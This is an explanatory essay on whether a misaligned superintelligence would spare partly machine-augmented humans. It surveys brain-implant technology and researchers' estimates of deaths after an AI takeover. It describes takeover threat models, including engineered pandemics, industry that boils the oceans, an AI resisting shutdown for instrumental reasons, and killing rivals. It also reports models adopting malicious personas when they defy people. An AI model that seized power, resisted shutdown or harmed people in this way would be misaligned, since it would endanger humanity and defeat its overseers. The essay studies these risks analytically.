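# Whether a misaligned superintelligence would keep partly machine-augmented humans alive

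## What does the question mean, and why do people ask it?

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every kind of thinking. Nobody has built one, but several heads of AI companies expect one soon, and some technologists have proposed that humans prepare by joining their own brains to machines. People in Silicon Valley call this "the merge". Its supporters hope that if machines surpass us, people who have become partly machine might keep up, or at least stay alive.

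That hope is hardest to justify if the superintelligence is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with what its makers, or people in general, want. Augmented humans here are living people whose biological brains still work and who have machine parts that extend the body or mind. Few writers have asked directly whether a misaligned superintelligence would keep them alive. Most of the relevant material comes from related debates about AI risk, economics, biology and ethics, and from the engineering of brain implants.

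### How merging became a proposal

Elon Musk widely publicized the idea in 2016. ScienceAlert's *Elon Musk says we're going to need brain implants* reports that he said "I don't love the idea of being a house cat" at a technology conference that summer and suggested adding "an AI layer" to the brain. He thought AI would otherwise leave humans behind "by a lot". Nautilus' *Will This "Neural Lace" Brain Implant Help Us Compete with AI?* (2016) traces the "neural lace" he had in mind to the fiction of Iain M. Banks.

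Musk gave the fuller argument that September in an interview with Sam Altman, his OpenAI co-founder, titled *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (2016). Musk argued that people already have a digital extension of themselves in their phones, computers and email, but that thumbs and keyboards pass information between it and the brain very slowly. He said the limbic system (the older, instinctive part of the brain) and the cortex (the thinking part) cooperate well enough that he had never met anyone who wanted to be rid of either. In his view, a fast enough link would let a digital layer work with both as well as they work with each other, making the person an "AI human symbiote". If everyone who wanted this could have it, Musk said, that would also solve the control problem (how to keep a powerful AI under human control), because "we are the AI, collectively".

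In that conversation, Musk worried more that a dictator or a thief would get hold of an AI than that an AI would develop hostile aims of its own. He founded Neuralink, an implant company, the same year. Its stated purpose was broader by April 2017, when he wrote that he wanted to "avoid AI becoming other" (Shen, *Elon Musk Invented Neuralink Because He's Worried About a Terminator-Style Attack*, 2017).

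Altman's 2017 essay *The Merge* describes merging as a gradual process that phones and social media feeds have already started, and that might end with electrodes in the brain or merely with everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. He argues that two species that both want to be dominant will fight, because only one can be, and that it would be better to form one team whose members care about each other. He calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario". The alternative he sees is for humanity to serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* explains that a bootloader is the program that prepares a computer for its main program and then goes inactive.

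Within the year, the software executive Alex Hudson pointed out in *We're not in the merge* (2017) that the plan "assumes the machines will want to bring us with them". Altman's essay gives a reason for humans to want a single team, but no reason for the AI to want one.

The idea has come back strongly since 2025, when Altman wrote that "the merge happens slowly", one of many such lines that the philosopher Émile Torres collects in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (2026). In January 2026 Altman and five co-founders launched Merge Labs, a brain-interface company with $252 million in seed funding. OpenAI was among the investors, and its *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the company's mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". That month Olson, in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (2026), reported that Musk was presenting higher production of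 Neuralink chips as a way for humans to keep pace with superintelligent systems that might go awry. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's effort to build such systems, wanted to put off having children until implants could augment their intelligence. In April the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix told the TED conference that people would resist brain chips for a while and then give in, since "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with", according to press coverage excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026). In September the futurist Ray Kurzweil joined Subsense, a start-up that wants to deliver its brain interface by having people snort nanoparticles, according to Fortune's *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026).

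Musk had long warned that humanity might be a biological bootloader for machine intelligence, but in October 2026 he said that humanity might count as a success if it spread superintelligence beyond Earth, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026). That kind of success would not obviously require any humans, augmented or not, to survive.

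Much of the discussion about merging with AI mixes two claims. The first is that merging early enough would prevent a separate, misaligned superintelligence from ever existing. The second is that if one did exist, people with machine parts would fare better under it than people without. Musk and Altman argue almost entirely for the first. Ordinary readers seem to take comfort in the second as well. Strad, a recent graduate writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes lying awake over AI and finding some relief in the idea of merging, because an AI that was part of us might have motives tied to ours. Strad also asks whether being connected to a superintelligence would give a person control of it, but has no answer. Whether or not the first claim is true, it doesn't establish what would happen to augmented people if prevention failed.

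### Why a superintelligence might not be kind

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, distinguish superintelligence from artificial general intelligence, which would do most thinking tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. A superintelligence might be "as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice". They count losing control of such a system as a danger that earlier arms races did not have, because the AI itself could win the race. This outcome is usually called an AI takeover, in which misaligned AIs gain effectively all power over the world. According to Torres, the chief executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all predict superintelligence within five years.

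The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a highly intelligent agent need not have good goals. Intelligence here means skill at reaching goals, and that skill does not determine which goals an agent has. Making a chess program stronger, for example, does not change its goal of winning. Similarly, an AI could understand human morality well enough to predict what would horrify us and still give that knowledge no weight in its choices. Some philosophers reply that a fully rational agent would recognise moral truths and act on them. The thesis also does not establish how likely bad goals are, and developers who train AI on human writing are hardly picking its goals at random. But it does imply that nobody can count on intelligence alone to make an AI kind, so its developers would have to make it kind or be lucky.

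An AI that is indifferent to humans could still be dangerous to them, because very different goals call for the same means. For example, an AI that wants only to prove as many theorems as possible has a reason to acquire more computers and electricity. It also has a reason to stop people from switching it off or rewriting its goal, since theorems would then go unproved. Much the same reasoning applies to an AI that wants to make profits or paintings. These reasons are called instrumental, because they are reasons to do, keep or remove something for its effect on some other goal. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro both argued that they would arise for most goals an AI might have. However, an AI with a small task that it can finish quickly has little use for more resources, and one that cares a great deal about obeying its makers has a reason to let them stop it. For an AI with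 open-ended goals and no such care, any case for sparing humans has to start from the fact that they occupy land, use energy and might interfere, though they might also be useful to it, at least for a time.

### From prosthetic limbs to uploads

"Partly machine" can describe a wide range of people. Musk told the podcaster Lex Fridman that anyone with a computer is "already a cyborg", according to Musk Wiki's *Merging with AI*. By that definition nearly everyone alive is augmented, so it makes little sense to ask whether augmented people would do better than the rest. The question has to be about people who are more closely connected to machines than a phone user is.

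Devices that replace or support a part of the body are among the more modest augmentations. Torres lists pacemakers and cochlear implants among those already in common use. A newer example is the prosthetic arm controlled by signals from the wearer's nerves. Phantom Neuro, a company developing one, has been signing up amputees for future studies, according to Neurotech Pulse's *Control, Communication, and Care*.

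Brain-computer interfaces go further: they read signals from the brain, write signals into it, or do both. Synchron's Stentrode implant senses brain activity but does not stimulate the brain, according to Medical Tubing and Extrusion. The German company CorTec makes an implant that does both. A stroke patient received its Brain Interchange system for stimulation to help recover movement, then used the same hardware to control a computer by thought. The company's chief executive told Alexander, in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, that this was, to their knowledge, the first case of its kind. Any real merging would need a channel into the brain, but that channel could also let somebody else, or an AI, influence the person.

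The next step is AI that works as part of a person's thinking. Naomi Bashkansky, who left OpenAI in July 2026 for a start-up named Conduit, describes what this might look like in 2027 in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (2026). She wears a band around her head and looks over some plots. A model turns her half-formed confusion into written instructions without her deciding to type anything, and AI agents carry them out while she makes coffee. Conduit plans to do this without surgery, so a closer connection need not require deeper hardware. Merging, in the strict sense, goes further and joins a brain and an AI so closely that they are meant to act as one agent.

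The most extreme case is the upload, a mind run on a computer after its brain is scanned. Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he would love this "full-on-crazy version" of the merge, and Torres reports that Altman has signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain uploaded when he dies. An upload has no biological parts, so arguments about the resources living tissue needs or how useful it is do not apply.

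### What implants can do in late 2026

Neuralink has the largest programme of the companies pursuing this. Its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received an implant in January 2024. A surgeon removed a disc of skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, the region that controls movement, as Vance describes in *The Merge*, a cover story for *LIFE*. Arbaugh can move a cursor by intending to. Many of the threads later pulled loose, and about 870 of the 1,024 electrodes lost contact with the tissue. Engineers rewrote the decoding software for the remaining ones, and his performance ended up better than before, according to Live in the Future.

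Neuralink has implanted its device in more than 30 people. In November 2026 it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had let it begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. The implant is still experimental, as Silverman points out in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists active studies of computer control, robotic-arm control and speech, and an upcoming study on restoring vision.

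Synchron avoids opening the skull by threading its electrodes into a blood vessel through the jugular vein. Ten people have received the first-generation device, and at least one has used it for more than five years. On 12 November 2026 the company stopped enrolling patients in trials of the second generation because of a problem with the lead, the wire that connects the electrodes to the electronics in the body. Synchron had believed that the lead solved the problem of connecting a brain implant to the rest of the system. The company had found no safety hazard, and the FDA had not asked for the pause, according to Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026).

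Data rates are hard to compare because companies report different measures. Huxiu gives the Stentrode an average signal bandwidth of 233 hertz, stable over twelve months, but that is the range of frequencies the device picks up, not how much a user can communicate. The research firm Sacra gives a more useful figure of 5 to 10 words a minute for typing with Synchron's system. Ordinary conversation runs at roughly 150 words a minute.

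Speech implants do far better than that comparison suggests. A man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control movement, has used an implant from the University of California, Davis at home for two years without researchers present. It decodes his intended speech with 99% accuracy, and he works full time, as Constantin reports in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (2026). In September 2026, the company Paradromics announced that the first person with its fully implanted device had talked with her grandchildren on a live phone call, choosing her own words.

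The nearest thing to a merge so far may be a Neuralink demonstration that Губайловский describes in *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли*. A participant in the speech trial called up the AI agent Grok by thought and gave it a task. This is remarkable for someone who cannot speak, but functionally he did what anyone with a keyboard does. The implant carried his intention out of his head, and a separate AI acted on it. None of the implants described here carries an idea or a chain of reasoning from a computer into a brain. Those that send signals into the brain do so to stimulate tissue as therapy.

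Merge Labs agrees that the technology is far off. Alex Blania, one of its founders, said in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* that they consulted scientists across the field and concluded that "nothing right now is actually on the path" to what they want. Today's implants usually cover one region of the brain and reach a few millimetres deep. Merge Labs hopes to use ultrasound to read activity across almost the whole brain, after adding proteins to the neurons that make their firing easier to detect. Delivering the proteins would presumably require a gene therapy, and no existing one spreads widely enough. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) reports that Neuralink received a patent on 17 November 2026 for a more exotic approach, though a patent doesn't show that the company can build it. Neurons grown outside the body would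 root themselves in the cortex, where light could be used to send them signals.

Even a perfect brain-machine interface might not let humans keep up with advanced AI. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) presents a model in which interfaces alone are not enough, because the brain's own capacity becomes the limit.

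Timing therefore weakens the hope. If superintelligence comes within five years and a real merge takes, in Blania's words, "many years", then the augmented humans it meets could be mostly a small number of patients with severe paralysis, along with people who have hearing implants and pacemakers. The main thing that could change this is AI speeding up the research itself, which OpenAI expects to happen at Merge Labs. No one knows how much AI would help with surgery, safety trials and slow-healing tissue.

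### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The question of whether a misaligned superintelligence would spare any humans applies to everyone, augmented or not. The answer might depend on how much the AI would give up by leaving us alone, or on whether it cares about us slightly, and neither has much to do with implants.

The hope that machine parts would protect people depends on augmented people being more likely than ordinary people to survive a takeover. A high chance of survival for augmented people would not show this, because an AI that left all humanity in peace would give ordinary people a high chance too. An AI that made the planet unliveable would leave both groups with almost no chance. Augmentation matters only if the AI's choices, or the manner of the takeover, affect the two groups differently. It could then raise or lower a person's chances, since an augmented human might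 look more useful to the AI than an ordinary one, or more like a rival.

Whether being spared would be good is a question about value, which cannot be settled by estimating *p* or *q*. Survivors might live comfortably but disempowered, with no say over the future. They might also live as components in somebody else's project, with a device in their heads that they do not control. A person could reasonably refuse the implant even if convinced that augmentation improves the chance of survival.

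## Would a misaligned superintelligence spare any humans at all?

How much machine parts could help a person survive a takeover depends on how ordinary people would fare. Researchers who have tried to estimate that disagree widely.

The most detailed estimate is Ryan Greenblatt's, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, humans would have about a 25% chance of going extinct, and about half the people now alive would die, on average across all the ways a takeover might go. By extinction he means that the takeover kills every human within 300 years. He also counts some forced changes to a person as death. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative, so the numbers are best read as a way of organising the argument.

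### How people would die

An AI might kill people to help it take power. An AI only slightly more capable than humanity faces missile strikes, sabotage and rival AIs, and an engineered virus could remove most of those threats at once. A much stronger AI is in less danger, so it has less reason to kill. Greenblatt adds that failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. But he also notes that human coups usually kill a small share of the population, and that an AI might want to keep human allies for a while. Critics reply that coup leaders need people to rule over and an AI doesn't. That objection is fair, but an AI that can gain power quietly still has little to gain from a massacre that might provoke a response.

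People might also die as a side effect of industry. If AIs built factories and power plants as fast as they could, the waste heat might boil the oceans, or the AIs might take apart the biosphere for energy and materials. Greenblatt thinks that AIs with effectively all the power and no motive to keep humans alive would end up killing everyone, most likely in this way.

Finally, an AI might actively want to kill or alter people. Humans are prominent in an AI's training, so it could end up with strange preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on ones less specific than the condition of the people alive now.

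### How the estimate adds up

Greenblatt's figures for the three causes are as follows. The tolls in the last column include the cases that end in extinction.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Overall toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die; about 30% of people die in expectation |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die in expectation |
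| A wish to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

The figure in the takeover row is for cases where industry has not already caused extinction. The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. This adds roughly 25 percentage points, bringing the expected share of people who die to about 50%.

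He does not show how he gets the 35%, but his other figures give a similar number. They imply that, if humanity does not go extinct, industry kills about 16% of people, the takeover about 21%, and deliberate harm perhaps 4%. If those risks are independent, together they kill about 36% of people.

Greenblatt estimates about a 25% chance that industry kills a large share of humanity. This estimate depends mostly on whether the AIs have any motive to spare us. He puts the chance of at least a small motive at 85%, and the chance that a small motive would not be enough at 20%. The chance that a small motive exists and is sufficient is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70%. He raises this to about 75% because there is perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs care much more than slightly, and because some AIs may not want rapid industrial growth.

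This estimate depends mostly on the 85% chance that the AI would care at least a little. One reader who found the reasoning sensible still put the chance of an AI caring "even a little bit" at no more than 10–15%. With 15% in place of 85%, the same multiplication gives a 12% chance that a small motive exists and is sufficient, and industry alone would probably kill most people. In the comments on Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Greenblatt first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and later lowered it to about 20%.

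### Why a small motive might be enough

An AI that wants as many resources as possible would lose only a tiny share of the resources it could reach by slowing down for humans for a month or a year. The universe is expanding, so distant galaxies keep moving permanently out of reach and a later start means reaching fewer of them, but this happens over billions of years.

Greenblatt thinks that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. It could build at full speed until it could make shelters, then move people into them, pausing construction if pollution would otherwise kill people before they were sheltered. Looking after them would then take very few resources. Even giving humanity a whole star would, in his view, use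 less than the AI would lose through the initial delay.

Leaving the Earth habitable would take more of the AI's resources, because it would have to do more of its building in space. Greenblatt still expects this to take less than a billionth of them. Keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth. An AI that cared slightly about humans could therefore boil the oceans and still keep people alive in shelters or as uploads.

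Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, had made a similar argument in reply to Soares. He estimated that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving the environment and even respecting gods they doubt exist. Christiano argued that with so little to gain, a slight preference for or against human survival would matter more than the resources.

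An AI that cared slightly about humans might still not spare them if it were impatient, because it might see a month's delay as a loss of far more than a billionth of what it wanted. But Greenblatt notes that impatient AIs are less likely to attempt a takeover, since they care less about distant rewards and are more willing to take a deal from humans now.

Competition between AIs seems more worrying. A few days' delay would hardly matter to AIs as a group, but one AI that gets a few days ahead of its rivals might win a much larger share of resources. So each AI might prefer that humans survive and still be unwilling to delay to spare them. Christiano considered this kind of conflict the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead quickly enough to keep such contests short, which would reduce this danger.

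The AI might also care slightly about humans but neglect to spare them. People and organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities unrelated to their main work, even when doing so would take few resources. Greenblatt thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might be better at this, but he doesn't rule out that it would neglect humans.

### Would an AI care even slightly?

Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for decades. In *But why would the AI kill us?* he argues that a completely indifferent AI would kill us for several reasons. Living things contain usable energy, and the AI can take it even though the Sun holds vastly more. If the AI ignored living things and used only the Sun, it might surround the Sun with collectors (a Dyson sphere), and the Earth would freeze. People who have built one superintelligence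 might also build another, and Soares thinks it would be easier to kill them than to watch them forever.

The researcher Carl Shulman disputed the last point, arguing that several superintelligent guards for every human would use little energy compared with the humans themselves. This seems right for an AI with full control of the planet. It's less reassuring for the period when the AI is still fighting for control and has few guards to spare.

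Soares's co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an AI would have no reason to spare humans merely because doing so would take few of its resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he notes that leaving a gap in a Dyson sphere for Earth's sunlight would mean giving up only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, which Arnault will not send to a stranger just because he can afford it.

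Commenters objected that Arnault does give to charity, and that humans would be asking to keep something they already have, a more modest request than asking for a gift. Another commenter imagined a much later AI replying that it had many predecessors, most of them machines, and that humans had no special claim to a planet. None of this undermines Yudkowsky's narrow point that if an AI has no wish to spare us, it doesn't matter how few resources sparing us would take.

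It is much harder to say whether it would have such a wish. Christiano argues that it might care slightly, because humans, the only highly intelligent minds we know, give some weight to the interests of weaker creatures. He thinks we would collectively spend more than a millionth of our resources on them. Humans evolved this concern without anyone trying to produce it, whereas developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for behaving kindly. It would therefore be surprising if we could be confident that these systems will care a million times less than we do.

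Soares replies in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022) that human kindness depends on many details of how human minds work, so a mind that differed in those details would probably lack anything we would recognise as niceness. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Yudkowsky argue that even an AI with a small preference for "free people getting what they want" could interpret that preference in many ways. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them. They add that its other preferences would interfere, so it would probably want to edit the humans it kept.

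Their examples make it hard to believe that slight caring would produce a good future, but they are less convincing as evidence that everyone would die. An AI that understood humans well and was trying to help them would know that they object to being killed, and wanting to help people usually involves paying some attention to their objections. The larger uncertainty is whether today's training makes AIs care at all or only makes them act as if they did. Soares considers the behaviour of current models weak evidence of caring, because a system can predict what a kind person would say without being kind. But nobody can show that these models don't care, so confidence either way is hard to justify.

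Separately, caring slightly about humans needn't lead an AI to give them a slight share of its resources. Someone who loves chess and mildly likes checkers might play chess every night rather than play checkers one evening in a hundred. Similarly, an AI might prefer a universe with humans to one without them, other things being equal, and still prefer an extra galaxy to humans. Even a billionth of the reachable universe could amount to an entire galaxy, with about a hundred billion stars, and an AI could do a great deal with that.

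Greenblatt answers that he means something stronger than a mild preference: the AI would actually give up a billionth of its resources, however much that turned out to be. He thinks this kind of caring is fairly natural, since even people who try to do the most good overall mostly wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain a galaxy. This definition makes his argument consistent but the 85% harder to accept, because many minds that "care a little" in the ordinary sense wouldn't meet it. An AI that judged the universe only by its final arrangement of matter, for instance, would have no reason to favour the humans already in it.

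### Could someone else pay for our survival?

An AI that didn't care about humans might still spare them to trade with someone who did. Greenblatt thinks trade accounts for roughly 60% of the case that an AI would have a small motive to spare humans, and the AI's own kindness for the other 40%. In the simplest version of the trade, the AI expects to meet aliens one day and keeps some humans alive in case the aliens would offer something for them. Few aliens would need to be interested, because they would have to offer so little.

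In acausal trade, the parties never communicate. Each predicts what the other would do and acts on that prediction. A civilisation that builds an AI that shares its values could use resources to further the goals of misaligned AIs elsewhere, provided those AIs spare their creators. A misaligned AI that foresaw this would have a reason to spare its own creators.

Simulations might work similarly. A surviving civilisation could simulate many AIs that believed they had just taken over, and reward the ones that left humans alone. A real AI might then spare humans because it couldn't tell whether it was in a simulation. Dávid Matolcsi defends this idea in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) and traces it to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson.

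Soares doubts most of this. A superintelligence could probably tell that it was in the real world, which contains far more computing power than any simulation humans could run. Simulators might also reward something other than mercy, and distant benefactors would have many other uses for their resources. He finds it more plausible that an AI would scan human brains and sell the scans to aliens, but most people would count being scanned and destroyed as dying. Either way, trade is a weak basis for an estimate because it depends on who else exists and what they want, and nobody has evidence about either.

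### Few deaths, or nearly everyone

The researcher John Clark Levin agrees with parts of Greenblatt's approach but doubts that a takeover would often kill many people and spare many others. Across all outcomes, including those with no takeover, he gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills fewer than 1% of people, a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, and an 8% chance of anything in between. His estimates imply that a takeover would kill about 89% of people in expectation, compared with Greenblatt's 50%.

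Levin's best argument is that humans would resist desperately if the oceans were about to boil, and the AI would then either lose or decide to exterminate them. An AI that cared enough to take power without bloodshed, but not enough to mind killing billions through pollution, would need an oddly precise level of concern. Levin also argues that defences such as hospitals, armies and power grids can keep deaths down for a long time, but that deaths may rise very quickly once they fail.

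Two of his other reasons are weaker. He compares takeovers to fatal airliner crashes, which often kill everyone aboard and seldom kill about half. But a superintelligence, unlike a crashing plane, might have a great deal of control over how many people survive. He also expects some misaligned AIs to act irrationally, because current models often seem confused or slip into a malicious persona when they defy people. That would make careful calculations about a billionth of the universe less relevant, though it is unclear how much of this behaviour would persist in a much more capable system.

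Levin's objection applies mainly to the roughly 25 percentage points of expected deaths that Greenblatt attributes to cases where humanity survives. An AI able to move everyone into shelters before the damage became lethal could avoid most of the resistance Levin describes. A weaker AI, or one that began expanding before it considered shelters, probably couldn't. Even on Levin's view, a takeover might leave a few people alive, and how the AI chose them would then matter a great deal.

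### What machine parts would change

None of these writers estimates the odds for augmented people separately, so we have to infer any effect from their figures. Greenblatt ranks keeping the Earth habitable as the option that takes the most resources, followed by keeping human bodies alive and then keeping uploads. This suggests that sparing people takes fewer resources the less they depend on a living planet. Somebody with artificial lungs and a synthetic food supply would presumably need a simpler shelter than other people.

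Keeping partly machine-augmented humans alive would probably be only slightly easier for the AI than keeping ordinary humans alive. In Greenblatt's account, most of the burden of sparing people comes from the delay while the AI gathers and houses them, and gathering augmented people would take about as long. The AI could also keep ordinary humans alive in a shelter without preserving the biosphere, so augmentation isn't needed for that. Augmented people with living brains would still need the AI to provide oxygen, nutrients and a steady temperature.

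A human body uses about 100 watts, roughly 20 of them in the brain. By Yudkowsky's figures, all of humanity could run on 800 gigawatts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If machines that used no power replaced everything but the brain in every person, the AI would save about 640 gigawatts. Growing food takes much more energy than the body gets from it, but even a hundred times that saving would be less than a trillionth of the Sun's output. Real machine parts use power and need maintenance, so a person linked to a large computer might well take more resources to keep alive than an ordinary one.

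Needing fewer resources would therefore save an augmented human only if the AI were willing to spend enough to keep them alive but not enough to keep an ordinary human alive. The resource gap between people with bodies and uploads is wider, though Greenblatt thinks it might be anywhere from nothing to a factor of a thousand. But an AI willing to support only uploads could scan ordinary people too. Already having an implant would help little with the scan, because current devices record from only a small part of the brain.

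Machine parts might matter more in a disaster that left the Earth harsher but still liveable. Someone whose implants helped them tolerate bad air or scarce food might outlive their neighbours, even if the AI ignored them all. Today's implants can't do this, and their users depend on companies and surgeons who might not survive the takeover.

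## Would the human part of a human-machine hybrid add anything?

An AI that cared nothing for people, and expected no reward for sparing them, might still keep some because they were useful. Augmentation looks most likely to help people survive here, because a person connected to a powerful computer can presumably do far more than a person without one. But a superintelligence that had taken over would control the computer as well, so it would keep the person only if the computer did better with a person attached.

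### From partner to bottleneck

Several writers doubt that the human part of a hybrid would add anything, at least for long. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with advanced AI, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) report that the AI researcher Hugo de Garis considers merging with AI pointless, because a computer could have vastly more processing power than a brain. The biological part would then be such a small share of the hybrid that the resulting mind would barely differ from a pure AI. Kurzweil supports connecting brains to computers but has made the same argument. He thought such connections would let people keep pace with AI for only a couple more decades.

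The human part of a hybrid could be useful even if it were a small share of the whole, but Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that it would get in the way. Adding narrow AI to a person may help at first, but the AI keeps improving while the brain stays as it is, so the brain becomes "nothing but a bottleneck in the combined system". Yampolskiy expects the brain to eventually lose its share of control, either openly or because it can't keep up. He allows that genetic enhancement or uploading might fix this, but says either would replace humanity with essentially a different species.

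A person could lose control of a hybrid and still survive, because the AI could ignore input from their brain without killing them. Yampolskiy's argument therefore removes one reason for the AI to keep the person alive, but it doesn't show that the AI would have a reason to kill them.

Another version of the argument relies on competition. Factories can make identical chips that run the same program, and chips exchange information far faster than people can speak or type. If many AI systems compete for energy and materials, those held back by living tissue will grow more slowly than the rest, and eventually few hybrids will remain, even if no AI decides that people are useless. This version applies only while AIs compete, because a single AI that had already beaten its rivals could keep an inefficient part indefinitely.

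Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that much depends on how engineers extend the brain. An artificial extension that works on the same principles as the brain, and is integrated with it gradually, might leave a person roughly human-like with their original values. That is a good answer to the worry that a merged person would no longer be human. But it does little to show that the human part would be useful, because a machine that works like a brain could presumably also work without being attached to one. Sotala and Yampolskiy ranked merging among the more promising medium-term responses to AI, but favoured uploads because a partly biological person would be held back by the speed of their biological part.

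### What the AI would compare

Suppose an AI values people only for what they help it achieve. Call the person's brain *b* and the machine connected to it *m*. The AI has a reason to keep the brain only if:

output(*b* and *m*) − output(*m* alone) > what *b*'s upkeep would yield elsewhere

The left side is the marginal human contribution, or what the hybrid achieves beyond what its machine part would achieve alone. The right side is the value the AI would get from the next best use of the energy, food and medical care that keep the person alive.

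Even if the human part adds something, the AI might get more by using the person's resources elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hybrid produces 1,003 units a year of whatever the AI wants, and the machine alone would produce 1,000. The resources that keep the person alive would produce 10 units a year if the AI used them for more computers. Since the person adds only 3, the AI would be better off by 7 units a year without the person.

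If an unaided person could produce 5 units, the hybrid would seem about 200 times as productive as an ordinary human. But 1,000 of the hybrid's units come from the machine, and the AI could have those without the person. Improving the machine wouldn't help. If the machine alone produced 1,000,000 units and the hybrid produced 1,000,003, the person would still add only 3, leaving the AI 7 units short.

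In this example, the person would be more useful without the implant, producing 5 units separately instead of adding 3. An implant makes somebody more worth keeping only if it increases what their own brain contributes. If brains could do something the AI needed, but speech and typing were too slow to convey it, a fast link might raise the person's contribution from 5 units to 15. The AI would then keep the connected person and have no such reason to keep the ordinary one. Musk's case for merging assumes that the slow link between brains and computers holds people back, but an implant would protect someone in this way only if the slow link also held the AI back.

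"*m* alone" has to mean the best the AI could do with that hardware, including by reprogramming it. A machine built around one person's brain might at first be nearly useless without that person, but this would protect them only until the AI had rewritten the software or replaced the machine. Removing a person also takes some effort, and if it used up 50 units, the AI in the example would need about seven years to recover them. But a person who might interfere with the machine would be a burden beyond their upkeep.

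The comparison covers only usefulness. An AI that produced a million units a year would lose less than a thousandth of one percent of its output by keeping the person, so even a slight preference for sparing people could outweigh the loss. An augmented human who failed the test might therefore survive anyway, but an ordinary human might survive for the same reason.

### Waiting for the brain

Because brains are slower than computers, the human contribution can be negative. Suppose a project would take a person 100 days, and a machine could take over 95 days' worth of the work. A machine 1,000 times as fast as the person would finish its share in a little over two hours, but the person would still need five days for the rest. Together they'd finish almost 20 times as fast as the person alone. Improving the machine could never raise that above 20, because the human steps would still take five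 days.

Under Amdahl's law, if a fraction *s* of the work stays at its original pace, the whole can never run more than 1/*s* times faster. With 5% of the steps at human pace, the limit is 1/0.05, or 20 times. A machine that could do all the steps itself would finish the project in 2.4 hours, about 50 times faster than the hybrid. The AI would want the person involved only if the human steps improved the result enough to justify the wait.

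Kitamura's model suggests why a hybrid couldn't skip those steps while the person remained in charge. It assumes that the thinking that makes a person's consent valid has to happen in that person's own brain. A machine can prepare the options, but however good it is, the person can genuinely agree only to as much as their brain can take in and weigh. Kitamura proposes raising this limit by adding living brain tissue grown from stem cells, although the model also assumes that adding more tissue puts the person's identity at greater risk. The work is purely theoretical, but it shows how a misaligned AI could avoid the limit much more easily than a cooperative one, by not asking for consent.

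The human part slows the machine only when the machine has to wait for it. A person who worked on a separate problem, or whom the AI consulted once a year, wouldn't slow it down. The bottleneck argument is therefore strongest against merging in the strict sense. A looser connection would avoid much of the delay, but it would also make the person easier to do without.

### What happened in chess

In chess, people have worked for decades with machines that came to surpass them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Kasparov then promoted Advanced Chess, in which players could consult a chess program, or engine, during the game. Engines were meant to calculate and check moves while people planned further ahead, according to *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research.

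From 2005 to 2008, eight "freestyle" chess tournaments let teams use any computer help they liked. These human-machine teams, nicknamed centaurs, outperformed both the best humans and the best machines, according to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024). Kasparov concluded that skill at handling several engines could make up for being a weaker chess player.

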